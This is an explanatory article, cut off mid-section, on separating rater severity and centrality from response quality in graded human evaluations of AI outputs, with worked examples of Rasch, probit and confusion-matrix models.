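# Separating Rater Severity from Response Quality in Graded Human Evaluations of AI Outputs

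## How a harsh or lenient grader distorts a comparison of AI systems

In graded human evaluation, people measure the quality of AI outputs by reading, watching or listening to them and giving each one a grade on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Developers average the grades to rank systems, to choose which version to release, and to train further models on human judgments. Each grade depends on both the output and the person grading it. Some people grade more harshly than others, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Researchers had been studying these habits for three-quarters of a century when *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogued them.

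A rater is the person who grades, a response is one AI output, and a criterion is one dimension of the grading, such as accuracy or coherence. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyses a typical case, OpenAI's summarisation dataset. Fifteen trained raters graded summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. For coherence, the instructions define a 1 (impossible to understand), a 4 (a bit hard to understand) and a 7 (perfectly clear), but each rater decides what deserves a 5 or a 6.

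More detailed instructions reduce that freedom but don't eliminate it. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with a written description for each of five bands. In their main experiment, two raters scoring the same translation still differed by 17 to 20 points on average, depending on how many translations they saw at once. When a rater scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points. So a good part of the disagreement between raters probably comes from lasting differences in how they score.

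### Latent quality and the habits of raters

Statistical models of grading assume that each response has a latent quality, an unobserved position on a continuous scale, and that grades reflect it imperfectly. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower grades than other raters to responses of the same quality, and leniency is the opposite. If two raters read the same summaries and one consistently gives a 4 where the other gives a 5, the first is more severe by one grade. Raters may differ in severity because they classify the same mistakes differently. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) suspected that, among raters marking errors in translations, some called an error minor where others called it major.

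Centrality is a tendency to use the middle of the scale and avoid its ends, as when a rater gives only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Extremity is the opposite tendency, as when a rater gives mostly 1s and 7s. Centrality narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad systems, and extremity widens it. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) treats harshness and centrality as separate continua, so a rater can be both harsh and central.

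These habits are easiest to see when everyone grades the same material. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined raters who had each scored the same roughly 100 translations, in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. One English–Japanese rater gave no score below 52, although most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another put most scores near 0 or 100. The most unusual rater scored every translation between 83 and 87.

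Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish expect harsh or lenient raters to distort results more in AI evaluation than in large exams. Testing companies use very large pools of trained raters, many of whom have done the work for years. AI developers often recruit through crowdsourcing sites or hire subject experts for a temporary project. These pools can be small, less well trained and less motivated, and a few unusual raters in a small pool can strongly affect the results. The difference is one of degree, since *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* cites many studies, mostly of essay scoring, in which some raters were substantially more severe or lenient than others. Professionals also differ in severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), trained professionals each received the same number of translations from every system, yet their average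 scores ranged up to 20% either side of the mean for English–German and up to 30% for Chinese–English.

### Log-odds and the normal curve

A model of grading has to turn a position on a continuous scale into a probability for each grade. Most models do this with log-odds or the normal curve.

If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 27% has log-odds of about −1, 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% of about 1, 88% of about 2 and 95% of about 3. Log-odds are measured in logits, and adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, a model can add and subtract effects without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. In Rasch models, which come from educational testing, the odds are those of receiving one grade rather than the grade below it, such as a 4 rather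 than a 3, and a rater's severity lowers the log-odds.

Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give a sense of the size. They took five raters who had judged 100 chatbot conversations for safety, answering questions about harm with no (0), unsure (1) or yes (2). Estimated severity ran from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. That spread of 2.49 logits means that, for the same conversation and question, the odds of the higher of two neighbouring answers were about twelve times as large with the most lenient rater as with the most severe. (Severity here means a tendency towards low numbers. On this scale a low number means no harm, so the "most severe" rater was the one who found the least harm.)

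If a rater perceives each response's quality with a random error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the grade depends on where the perceived quality falls relative to the rater's cutpoints, the points on the latent scale that separate adjacent grades. The rater gives a 4 or a 5 whenever the perceived quality exceeds the cutpoint between 3 and 4. This happens 84% of the time if the true quality is one standard deviation of the error above that cutpoint, and 50% of the time if it is exactly at the cutpoint. A harsh rater's cutpoints are all higher than other raters' cutpoints. A rater with strong centrality has outer cutpoints so extreme that few responses fall beyond them. After rescaling, log-odds and the normal curve give almost the same probabilities, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

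### Two raters and two systems

Suppose two raters grade responses from systems A and B on a scale from 1 to 5. Both rate A one point higher than B, but one rater is one point harsher than the other. They also grade different mixes of responses.

| Rater | Grade for A | Grade for B | Responses from A | Responses from B | Rater's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.5 | 3.5 | 80 | 20 | 4.3 |
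| Harsh | 3.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 80 | 2.7 |

System A's raw mean is (80 × 4.5 + 20 × 3.5) / 100 = 4.3, and B's is 2.7. The gap is 1.6, although neither rater sees a gap larger than 1. The extra 0.6 comes from the assignment, which sent most of A's responses to the lenient rater. In general, if the true gap is d, the raters differ in severity by s, and the lenient rater grades a share p of A's responses and 1 − p of B's, the raw gap is d + (2p − 1)s. The assignment can also make the worse system score higher. If d is 1, p is 0.2 and s is 2, the raw gap is −0.2.

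Subtracting each rater's own mean from that rater's grades, which statisticians call centring, removes severity but can also remove part of the real difference in quality between the systems. Here, the lenient rater's grades become +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and the harsh rater's become +0.8 and −0.2. System A now averages 0.32 and B averages −0.32, a gap of 0.64 instead of the true 1.0. Centring overcorrects because the raters' means differ by 1.6, of which only 1.0 is severity. The other 0.6 arises because the lenient rater mostly graded the better system. In general, the centred gap is 4p(1 − p)d, which doesn't depend on severity but equals the true gap, d, only when p is one half.

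Estimating the system and rater effects together works here. An additive fit models each grade as a baseline plus a system term, a rater term, and error, and finds the terms that jointly come closest to the data. The rater term absorbs the overall level of each rater's grades, so the system term depends on how each rater graded A relative to B. That difference is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 for the lenient rater and 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 for the harsh one, so the fit returns a gap of 1.0 between the systems and, correctly, a severity difference of 1.0 between the raters. The fit could not separate the two effects if the lenient rater had graded only A and the harsh rater only B.

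### What z-scores remove

Evaluators often convert grades to z-scores by subtracting the rater's mean, as in centring, and then dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's grades. Dividing helps when one rater spreads grades more widely than another. In the example, both raters have the same spread, so dividing changes the unit without correcting any distortion.

Z-scores are reasonable when every rater sees the same mix of responses. *ELQA* (2022), an evaluation of answers to questions about English, used them on a 1-to-5 scale because some raters might be more generous than others. Its raters graded five answers to each question, one from each of three systems and two from human posts, which kept the mix even. Z-scores can mislead when the mixes differ. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives the example of a translation that scores 50 out of 100. Even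 if the rater is equally strict throughout, the translation's z-score is 0 beside scores of 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 beside 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 beside 25, 75 and 100.

Knowles then looked for the effect in real rankings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition that ranked systems by z-scores. If z-scores removed only the differences between raters, deleting the worst system should not change the order of the others. It changed the order in 18 of 25 rankings in the newer format, where raters scored a document's segments one by one in their original order and a batch often held only some of the systems. It changed the order in 4 of 21 rankings in the older format, where nearly every batch included every system. Many of the changes were small, with two close systems swapping places. But in the 2020 English–German ranking, halving the scores of the human translations moved one system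 from just below another to significantly above it.

Riley and colleagues simulated repeated evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings of translations and measured how often a second evaluation would confirm the significant differences found in the first. Using z-scores made this more likely, most clearly when each rater's mix of systems was left to chance. The formulas above suggest why. At a mild imbalance, with p at 0.55, centring shrinks the true gap by only 1%, while the raw means carry an error of a tenth of the severity difference, so leaving the grades alone is usually worse. But if the imbalance is strong and the raters are in fact equally severe, the raw means are right and centring distorts the comparison. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking can be repeatable and still be wrong. They recommend z-scores only weakly, and put much more weight on having the same rater grade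 all the systems' outputs for a given input.

### Why agreement statistics do not solve the problem

Many evaluations check their raters only by reporting how much they agree. A common measure for ordered grades is quadratic weighted kappa. It is calculated by dividing the average squared difference between two raters' grades on the same responses by the average squared difference expected if their grades were paired at random, then subtracting the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

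Two raters might order all responses identically, with one always giving a grade one lower than the other. If each rater's grades have a standard deviation of 1, the squared difference is 1 on every response and would average 3 under random pairing, so kappa is 0.67. Two equally severe raters whose grades correlate at 0.67 have the same kappa. An additive fit would remove all of the first pair's disagreement and none of the second's, but kappa alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Calculating kappa also leaves the systems' means unchanged. Niu and colleagues likewise note that agreement statistics in general summarise disagreement but cannot adjust a grade for it.

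Kappa also depends on how the grades are distributed. In the summarisation data, it ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, even though pairs of raters gave exactly the same factual accuracy grade 68.5% of the time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to skewed grades, since most raters rarely used the lower part of the scale.

Correlations are even worse at revealing differences in severity, because they ignore the overall level of the grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The models differed in severity by up to 219 points, but their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, which makes them look interchangeable.

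### Means near the ends of the scale

The additive fit in the example used the grades themselves, which treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Grades are only ordered, so these steps may differ. Even when a rater's cutpoints are evenly spaced, the mean grade rises more slowly with quality near the top of the scale, because a response that already gets mostly 5s can't score much higher.

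Suppose a rater's four cutpoints lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the error in perceived quality has a standard deviation of 1. Responses with latent qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then receive mean grades of 3.00, 3.93, 4.62 and 4.93, respectively. Each one-unit increase in quality raises the mean grade by a smaller amount, first 0.93, then 0.69, then 0.31.

Differences in severity make this worse because they change which part of the curve applies to each rater. Suppose system A has a quality of 2 and system B a quality of 1. A lenient rater whose cutpoints are all one unit lower gives them mean grades of 4.93 and 4.62, while a harsh rater whose cutpoints are all one unit higher gives them 3.93 and 3.00. The lenient rater seems to find the systems almost equal and the harsh rater seems to find them far apart, though both perceive the same difference in quality. Adding one fixed number per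 rater to the raw grades cannot reconcile them. Z-scores cannot either because, as Knowles and Lo point out, they shift and stretch a rater's scores but keep the shape of the distribution. The summarisation raters gave many 7s for accuracy and coherence, so their grades were in this region near the top of the scale. There, the model has to include the rater's term on the latent scale, before the cutpoints turn quality into grades.

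## The many-facet Rasch model: one severity number per rater

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one severity number and subtracts it on the latent scale, before thresholds turn quality into grades. It grew out of a model for exam questions with right and wrong answers, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In Rasch's model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

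log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

In 1978 David Andrich extended the model to ordered grades. Andrich's rating scale model applies the same subtraction to every step from one grade to the next, with a separate threshold for each step:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − τ_k

John Michael Linacre's many-facet model of 1989 also subtracts the severity of the rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

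For graded AI outputs, the symbols have these meanings:

- P_k is the probability that a given rater gives a given response grade k on a given criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the grade below.
- θ (theta) is the latent quality of the response.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. High grades are harder to get on a criterion with a larger δ.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the rater.
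- τ_k (tau) is the step threshold between grades k − 1 and k.

The terms on the right are in logits, so one logit of extra severity lowers the odds of a higher grade as much as one logit of lost quality does. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this formula to summaries graded from 1 to 5, fitting it separately to human raters and to language models acting as raters.

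In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes defines a facet as any factor that analysts assume affects scores systematically. Responses, criteria and raters are three facets, and an analyst can add others, such as the task, by subtracting a term for each.

Adding 1 to every quality and every severity would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a zero point. Eckes sets the average severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero and makes the step thresholds sum to zero. A severity of 0 then means that the rater is as severe as the pool's average. If the whole pool is harsh, the analyst can't tell from the severities. Eckes suggests benchmark ratings for that case.

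### Step thresholds

At a step threshold, two adjacent grades are equally likely. Suppose the thresholds on a scale from 1 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and there is no criterion term. A 3 is then the most likely grade when quality minus severity is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the estimated thresholds on either side of a grade are in the wrong order, no such interval exists, so that grade is never the most likely. Eckes takes disordered thresholds as a sign that the rating scale isn't working properly, but notes that they are mathematically possible in the model.

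Cutpoints, unlike step thresholds, can't come out in the wrong order. The two also behave differently when an analyst merges grades. Merging grades 1 and 2 only deletes the cutpoint between them. But if the original grades fit a Rasch model, the merged grades no longer fit the same model, as Andrich points out in *Distinctive and incompatible properties of two common classes of IRT Models*. The choice between step thresholds and cutpoints therefore matters more than the choice between log-odds and the normal curve.

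### From log-odds to grades

The formula gives the odds of each grade against the grade below. Multiplying these odds from the bottom of the scale upwards gives the odds of each grade against a 1. To get probabilities, divide by the total so that they add up to 1. With no criterion term:

P_k = w_k / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5)

Here w_1 is 1, and for higher grades w_k = exp[(θ − α − τ_2) + … + (θ − α − τ_k)].

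Suppose a rater of severity +0.5 grades a response of quality 1, with the thresholds above. Quality minus severity is 0.5, so the log-odds of the four steps are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and their running totals are 2, 3, 3 and 2. The weights for grades 1 to 5 are therefore 1, 7.4, 20.1, 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum, about 55.9, gives probabilities of 1.8%, 13.2%, 35.9%, 35.9% and 13.2%, and the expected grade is 3.46. The same calculation for a rater of severity −0.5 gives an expected grade of 4.22.

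The table repeats this for other qualities. The gaps are calculated from unrounded grades.

| Latent quality | Expected grade, severity +0.5 | Expected grade, severity 0 | Expected grade, severity −0.5 | Gap between harsh and lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.54 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.87 | 4.22 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 4.48 | 4.67 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 4.79 | 4.87 | 0.20 |

The two raters are one logit apart in every row, but the gap between their grades shrinks from 0.91 to 0.20, so no fixed correction works. Adding 0.76 to the harsh rater's grades would be right on average for responses of quality 1, but it would raise the expected grade for quality 3 from 4.67 to 5.43, above the top of the scale.

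The gap between harsh and lenient raters depends on the variance of the grade. In this model, a small change in severity shifts the expected grade by that amount multiplied by the variance. For a rater of average severity, the variance is 0.77 at quality 1 and 0.20 at quality 3, where most grades are 5s. In an evaluation of strong AI systems, harsh and lenient raters may therefore look similar only because nearly all responses are good.

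### The fair average

Estimated qualities are in logits, which mean little to most readers of an evaluation, so analysts often convert them into fair averages. A response's fair average is the grade the model predicts from a rater of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty. The table lists fair averages in the column for severity 0. A response of quality 1 has a fair average of 3.87, whether the harsh rater or the lenient one graded it.

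Eckes shows the effect with essays from TestDaF, a German exam for foreign applicants to German universities. Eighteen trained raters scored 307 essays on three criteria, using a four-point scale from 2 to 5. Most essays had two raters, and each writer's level was the average grade, rounded. The two most severe raters graded one writer's essay, and its average of 4.33 rounded to level 4, while its fair average of 4.84 rounded to level 5. Another writer had one very harsh rater and one very lenient one, whose effects almost cancelled out, so the average of 3.83 was close to the fair average of 3.88.

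Fair averages would have changed the level of 53 writers, or 17.3%, moving 41 down and 12 up. Raw and fair averages had a correlation of 0.96, so many decisions can change even when the correlation is high. Eckes concludes that the adjustment prevented about one-sixth of the writers from possibly being misclassified. But the exam had no independent measure of their ability, so the 17.3% shows how much the adjustment matters, and treating those changes as corrections depends on trusting the model.

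Raters can have fair averages too, calculated for a response of average quality. In the same data, two raters had almost identical mean grades, 3.45 and 3.48. Their fair averages were 3.15 and 3.94, because the more lenient rater had graded weaker essays. A monitor who looked only at mean grades would have judged them equally severe, although their severities differed by 2.85 logits.

Researchers also use fair averages as reference scores. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calculates them from 12 selected raters for each aspect of second-language essays and measures how closely one randomly chosen rater's scores follow them.

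Fair averages correct for who did the grading, but they keep the original scale's compression near the top. When two strong systems are close together, the difference in logits better reflects the difference in quality.

### How much raters differ in educational testing

Language testers have measured rater severity for decades, mostly in writing and speaking exams. In the TestDaF essays, severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, a spread of 4.64. An essay's odds of getting the higher of two adjacent grades were therefore about 100 times as high with the most lenient rater as with the most severe. The two raters' fair averages differed by 1.23 points on a scale from 2 to 5.

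The size of a logit depends on how much random error the grading contains. With less error, both the qualities and the severities spread out further in logits, so it helps to compare the raters' spread with that of the people they graded. The TestDaF writers spanned 14.93 logits, about three times as much as the raters. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, found nearly the same ratio in a later, larger session of the exam, where 29 raters spanned 4.26 logits.

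These raters were trained specialists who were regularly monitored. The 2005 paper also cites studies in which differences in severity remained after training, and one in which they lasted three years in groups of raters. Eckes quotes the language tester Tim McNamara's advice to train each rater to be self-consistent, and to compensate statistically for the stable differences that remain between raters.

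Other assessments show smaller spreads. *Consistency Analysis of Assessment Boards in University Entrance Examinations in Spain* reports that the average severity of marking in Valencian language differed by 0.71 logits between two universities. In *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching*, eight supervisors who rated apprentice teachers spanned 2.37 logits, or 1.30 without the most lenient supervisor. A range depends heavily on one or two unusual raters and tends to grow with the number of raters.

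How much raters differ in severity also depends on the task. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, Eckes (2020) had nine regular raters and one expert mark short answers to listening questions as right or wrong, using a list of correct answers. The raters' severities ranged only from −0.02 to 0.26 logits, while the examinees' abilities spanned 8.20 logits. The differences between raters were still statistically significant because each rater had marked nearly 3,000 answers.

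A review of 79 studies by Hoyt and Kerns, cited in Eckes's 2005 paper, likewise found that rater effects accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in ratings, and for 49% when raters had to infer the quality they were rating, as in overall judgments of achievement. These figures include raters' reactions to particular people, which a single severity number can't capture. Grading an AI's answer for helpfulness probably resembles essay marking, while checking a short factual answer against a key resembles the listening test, so evaluators can expect much larger differences in severity when grading helpfulness.

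Replacing people with language models doesn't necessarily reduce the spread in severity. The twelve models that Sunkavalli tested on Brazilian essays spanned 2.72 logits. On ASAP, another collection of student essays, the two trained human raters for each set differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the language models spanned 15% to 33% of it. Two raters will usually span a narrower range than twelve raters, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

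### Total scores and invariance

In the many-facet Rasch model, a response's total score contains all the information its grades provide about its quality, once the analyst knows which raters graded it on which criteria. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

This follows from the weights above. Each step up the scale adds one θ to the exponent, so a grade of k adds (k − 1)θ. If the raters grade independently, the probability of all the grades is the product of their separate probabilities, and multiplying adds the exponents. The quality θ is therefore multiplied by the total number of steps, regardless of which raters gave them. By the same reasoning, the total of a rater's grades is sufficient for that rater's severity.

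In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, Linacre explains that the most likely value of each parameter is the one at which the expected total equals the observed total. Suppose two raters of severity +0.5 each give a response a 4, with the thresholds used earlier. The response's estimated quality is about 1.67, the value at which such raters would give a 4 on average. If two raters of severity −0.5 give another response the same grades, its estimated quality is about 0.67, which is lower by exactly the difference in severity.

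Because the total score is sufficient for estimating quality, the estimate is the same whether a harsh rater gives a 5 and a lenient rater a 3, or the other way round. The harsh rater's 5 is more surprising, but the model doesn't give it more weight. How surprising a grade is affects only the statistics that analysts use to check how well the grades fit the model.

Rasch theorists most value invariance, also called specific objectivity. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) defines it for exams to mean that a comparison between two students should not depend on which questions they answered, and a comparison between two questions should not depend on which students answered them. With raters, a comparison between two responses should not depend on who graded them.

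The model has this property because severity cancels out. Suppose a rater grades responses A and B, and gives one of them a 4 and the other a 3. The odds that A got the 4 are

exp(θ_A − α − τ_4) / exp(θ_B − α − τ_4) = exp(θ_A − θ_B)

The rater's severity and the threshold both cancel out. If A is one logit better than B, A gets the higher grade in 73% of such cases, whether the rater is harsh or lenient. Severity does still affect the expected grades in the table.

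### Should the data fit the model?

The cancellation works only if the grades follow the model, and real grades may not. Some raters may separate good responses from bad ones more sharply than other raters do, which psychometricians describe as a difference in discrimination. When that happens, Rasch theorists look for a fault in the raters, the criteria or the definition of quality. Other psychometricians usually add parameters to the model, such as a discrimination parameter for each rater.

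The first argument for the Rasch model is that when raters also differ in discrimination, which of them is harsher can depend on the quality of the response. Suppose raters only pass or fail responses, and the log-odds of a pass are the rater's discrimination times the difference between the response's quality and the rater's severity. Rater X has a severity of 0 and a discrimination of 1, while rater Y has a severity of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. For a response of quality 0, the log-odds are 0 for X and −1 for Y, so X passes it 50% of the time and Y 27%. For a response of quality 2, the log-odds are 2 and 3, and the chances are 88% and 95%. Y is therefore harsher than X on the weaker response and more lenient on the stronger one.

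Andrich (1998) makes this argument about exam questions. If the questions differ in discrimination, their order of difficulty can depend on who takes the exam, and estimating the discriminations removes invariance from the model. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, add that the order of difficulty defines what an exam measures. If division is harder than addition for only some pupils, an arithmetic score doesn't mean the same thing for every pupil.

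Rasch theorists therefore don't choose the model for its fit to a particular dataset. In *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, Andrich (2002) argues that the case for the model rests on the requirement of invariant comparisons, so when data deviate from it, analysts should ask whether something went wrong with the test. Linacre's Winsteps explanation gives bored students and an incorrect scoring key as examples. If the key is wrong, the analyst should correct it rather than add parameters to describe its effects.

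In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this approach to nine language models' ratings of social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the step thresholds were badly out of order, so the answer scales weren't working as intended. Agreement would not have revealed this, since Krippendorff's alpha on the violence question was 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers who built the dataset had found a similar problem with human raters on the genocide question, and reduced its five answers to two.

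Critics object that removing whatever doesn't fit can change what a test measures. Goldstein and Blinkhorn (1982), in *The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit*, imagine a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. If some pupils are better at algebra and others at geometry, the geometry questions will fit badly. If the proportions were reversed, the algebra questions would. The misfit reflects the mix of questions the designers chose and doesn't show that either kind is bad. Similarly, if most criteria in an AI evaluation concern style, accuracy may appear to be the faulty criterion.

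Goldstein and Blinkhorn also doubt that a good fit proves much. They cite an example where another model with a single dimension fitted the data as well as Rasch's but gave very different estimates of individual ability. They also cite a comparison in which the average share of questions found to fit badly rose from 16% to 69% when a more sensitive test of fit was used. And a Rasch model can fit well even when the questions measure two separate abilities. Linacre concedes this last point but replies that Rasch analysts now routinely check for further dimensions.

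Linacre also proposes a simulation to show that only Rasch models, or close approximations to them, deliver invariance. The simulation would generate answers from each type of model, split people into high and low scorers, and estimate question difficulty separately in each half. Linacre says the two sets of estimates will match only for Rasch models. But this result applies to answers that a Rasch model generated. If real raters differ in discrimination, leaving those differences out of the model doesn't make comparisons invariant. When a rater passes only one of two responses that are one logit apart, rater X would still pass the better one 73% of the time, and rater Y 88%.

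Small departures from the model may do little harm. *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (2018) cites studies in which Rasch estimates stayed reasonably stable even though the model fitted badly. It also notes that simple totals are easier to explain to the people being scored, which matters when a score decides their future.

Recent larger models relax several assumptions at once. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists four that may fail: that raters are equally consistent, that latent quality follows a normal curve, that a rater is equally severe towards everyone, and that severity stays the same as grading proceeds. Some larger models assume the normal curve, but Linacre's version doesn't need it. Relaxing each assumption can make the description more accurate, but it requires more data and makes severity harder to summarise in one number.

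In *Controversy and the Rasch model*, Andrich describes the two sides as incompatible paradigms in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense. For AI evaluation, the better choice seems to depend on what the evaluator can still change. A developer testing a rubric for repeated use can reword a criterion, merge grades or retrain a rater, and the Rasch approach helps find what needs fixing. Once the developer has the grades and must rank the systems, the only changes still possible are merging grades or discarding data. At that point, a larger model is usually the better choice if the raters clearly differ in more than severity.

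## Giving each rater their own thresholds

One severity number per rater moves all of that rater's thresholds up or down together, so it can't describe centrality, the tendency to avoid both ends of the scale. Eckes and Jin (2021) point out that analysts who use the severity-only model have to look for centrality afterwards, with statistics calculated from the model's output. These statistics can identify unusual raters, but they don't correct the quality estimates. If each rater has their own thresholds, fitting the model also corrects the estimates.

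The cumulative probit model does this with the normal curve. The probability that rater j gives a response a grade above k is

P(grade above k) = Φ(quality − c_jk)

Here c_jk is rater j's cutpoint between grades k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. On a scale from 1 to 5, each rater has four cutpoints. The expected grade is 1 plus the sum of the four probabilities, because each cutpoint that the perceived quality exceeds adds one grade.

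Suppose rater P's cutpoints are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and rater Q's are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Both sets average zero, so the raters are equally severe overall, but Q reserves 1s and 5s for more extreme responses.

| Latent quality | Expected grade from P | Expected grade from Q | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.38 | 1.76 | +0.38 |
| −1 | 2.07 | 2.31 | +0.24 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.69 | −0.24 |
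| 2 | 4.62 | 4.24 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 4.93 | 4.69 | −0.24 |

Q looks harsh on good responses and lenient on bad ones. If both raters grade an even mix of good and bad responses, a severity-only model will estimate the same severity for both and correct nothing.

With an uneven mix, the severity correction can make quality estimates less accurate. Suppose Q has graded only responses of quality 2. A severity-only model that starts from P's cutpoints has to raise them all by 0.61 to match Q's mean grade of 4.24, which makes Q appear harsh. If Q then grades responses of quality −2 and the grades average 1.76, the estimated quality is −0.77 with the correction and −1.39 without it. The uncorrected estimate is half as far from the true value.

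A central rater, who rarely gives the top grade, can still help to separate strong AI systems if the analysis accounts for that rater's cutpoints. Between qualities 2 and 3, Q's expected grade rises by 0.45 and P's by only 0.31, because Q's top cutpoint, 2.5, lies between these two qualities, whereas P already gives mostly 5s to both.

### From one number per rater to twenty

Models differ in how many numbers they use to describe a rater. The table gives the count for a five-point scale.

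| Description of the rater | Numbers per rater | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | Severity |
| Shift and stretch | 2 | Severity, plus centrality or extremity across the whole scale |
| Free cutpoints | 4 | A separate standard for each step up the scale |
| Confusion matrix | 20 | Any mix of grades for each true grade |

Shift-and-stretch models are common in market research, where people rate products on fixed scales. For graded responses, the model multiplies the perceived quality by the rater's stretch, adds the rater's shift, and compares the result with cutpoints that all raters share. This is equivalent to giving the rater personal cutpoints:

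c_jk = (c_k − shift_j) / stretch_j

A stretch of 0.6 changes P's cutpoints to −2.5, −0.83, 0.83 and 2.5. The expected grade at quality 2 is then 4.18, close to Q's 4.24, so two numbers describe Q quite well. They would fit a rater less well if that rater shared P's lower three cutpoints but almost never gave a 5, because stretching the scale enough to fit the top cutpoint would also move the others.

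*Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* (Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, 2001) developed a model of this type for a customer satisfaction survey. Some respondents use only the middle of a rating scale, while others use only the upper or lower end. Adjusting for these habits led to very different conclusions about how the answers were correlated. The adjusted ratings were also more closely related to what customers bought. This is stronger evidence for the adjustment than a better fit to the ratings would be, because purchases don't depend on how a customer uses a rating scale.

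Each rater's habits are hard to estimate from a few answers. McCulloch and Rossi's *rscaleUsage*, an R function that fits the model, comes with a warning against using it on surveys with few questions. An AI evaluation has the same problem when many raters each grade only a handful of responses.

A Rasch model can also stretch the shared step thresholds by multiplying them by a separate number for each rater. *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) follows a Rasch extension of this kind by Jin and Wang and places raters on a continuum from strong centrality to strong extremity.

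A confusion matrix needs many more numbers. For each true grade, it lists the probability that the rater gives each possible grade. On a five-point scale, it has five rows of five probabilities. Each row adds up to 1, so only four of its numbers need to be estimated, or 20 per rater. The model, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, assumes that each item belongs to one true category and estimates the categories and the raters' matrices together. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

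Unlike ordered cutpoints, the matrix can represent a rater who misread the instructions and gave 1s to the best responses. But the model ignores the order of the grades, so seeing a rater give a 4 to a true 5 doesn't help it estimate how that rater grades a true 4. It also treats all responses with a true grade of 4 as equally good, which is a drawback when comparing two strong systems of similar quality.

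The rows for rare grades are especially hard to estimate. If almost all responses deserve a 4 or a 5, a rater's grades contain little information about how they would grade a true 1. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard method of fitting the model often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this with a prior roughly equivalent to adding eight imaginary grades to each row, 60% of them correct. On the seven-point scale of the summarisation data, the model would need 42 numbers per rater for each criterion, compared with six cutpoints.

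The hierarchical rater model is a compromise that keeps the true categories but, in the version that *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes, replaces the matrix with the rater's severity and a slope for how well the rater detects the categories. A second level, such as a Rasch model, relates the true categories to the ability of the person assessed. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Uto and Ueno object that the number of true grades to estimate grows quickly with the number of people and tasks. This objection is weaker in AI evaluation, where evaluators often want to know the quality of each response as well as the ability of the system.

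### Separate thresholds in a Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet model also has a version in which each rater has their own step thresholds:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α_j − τ_jk

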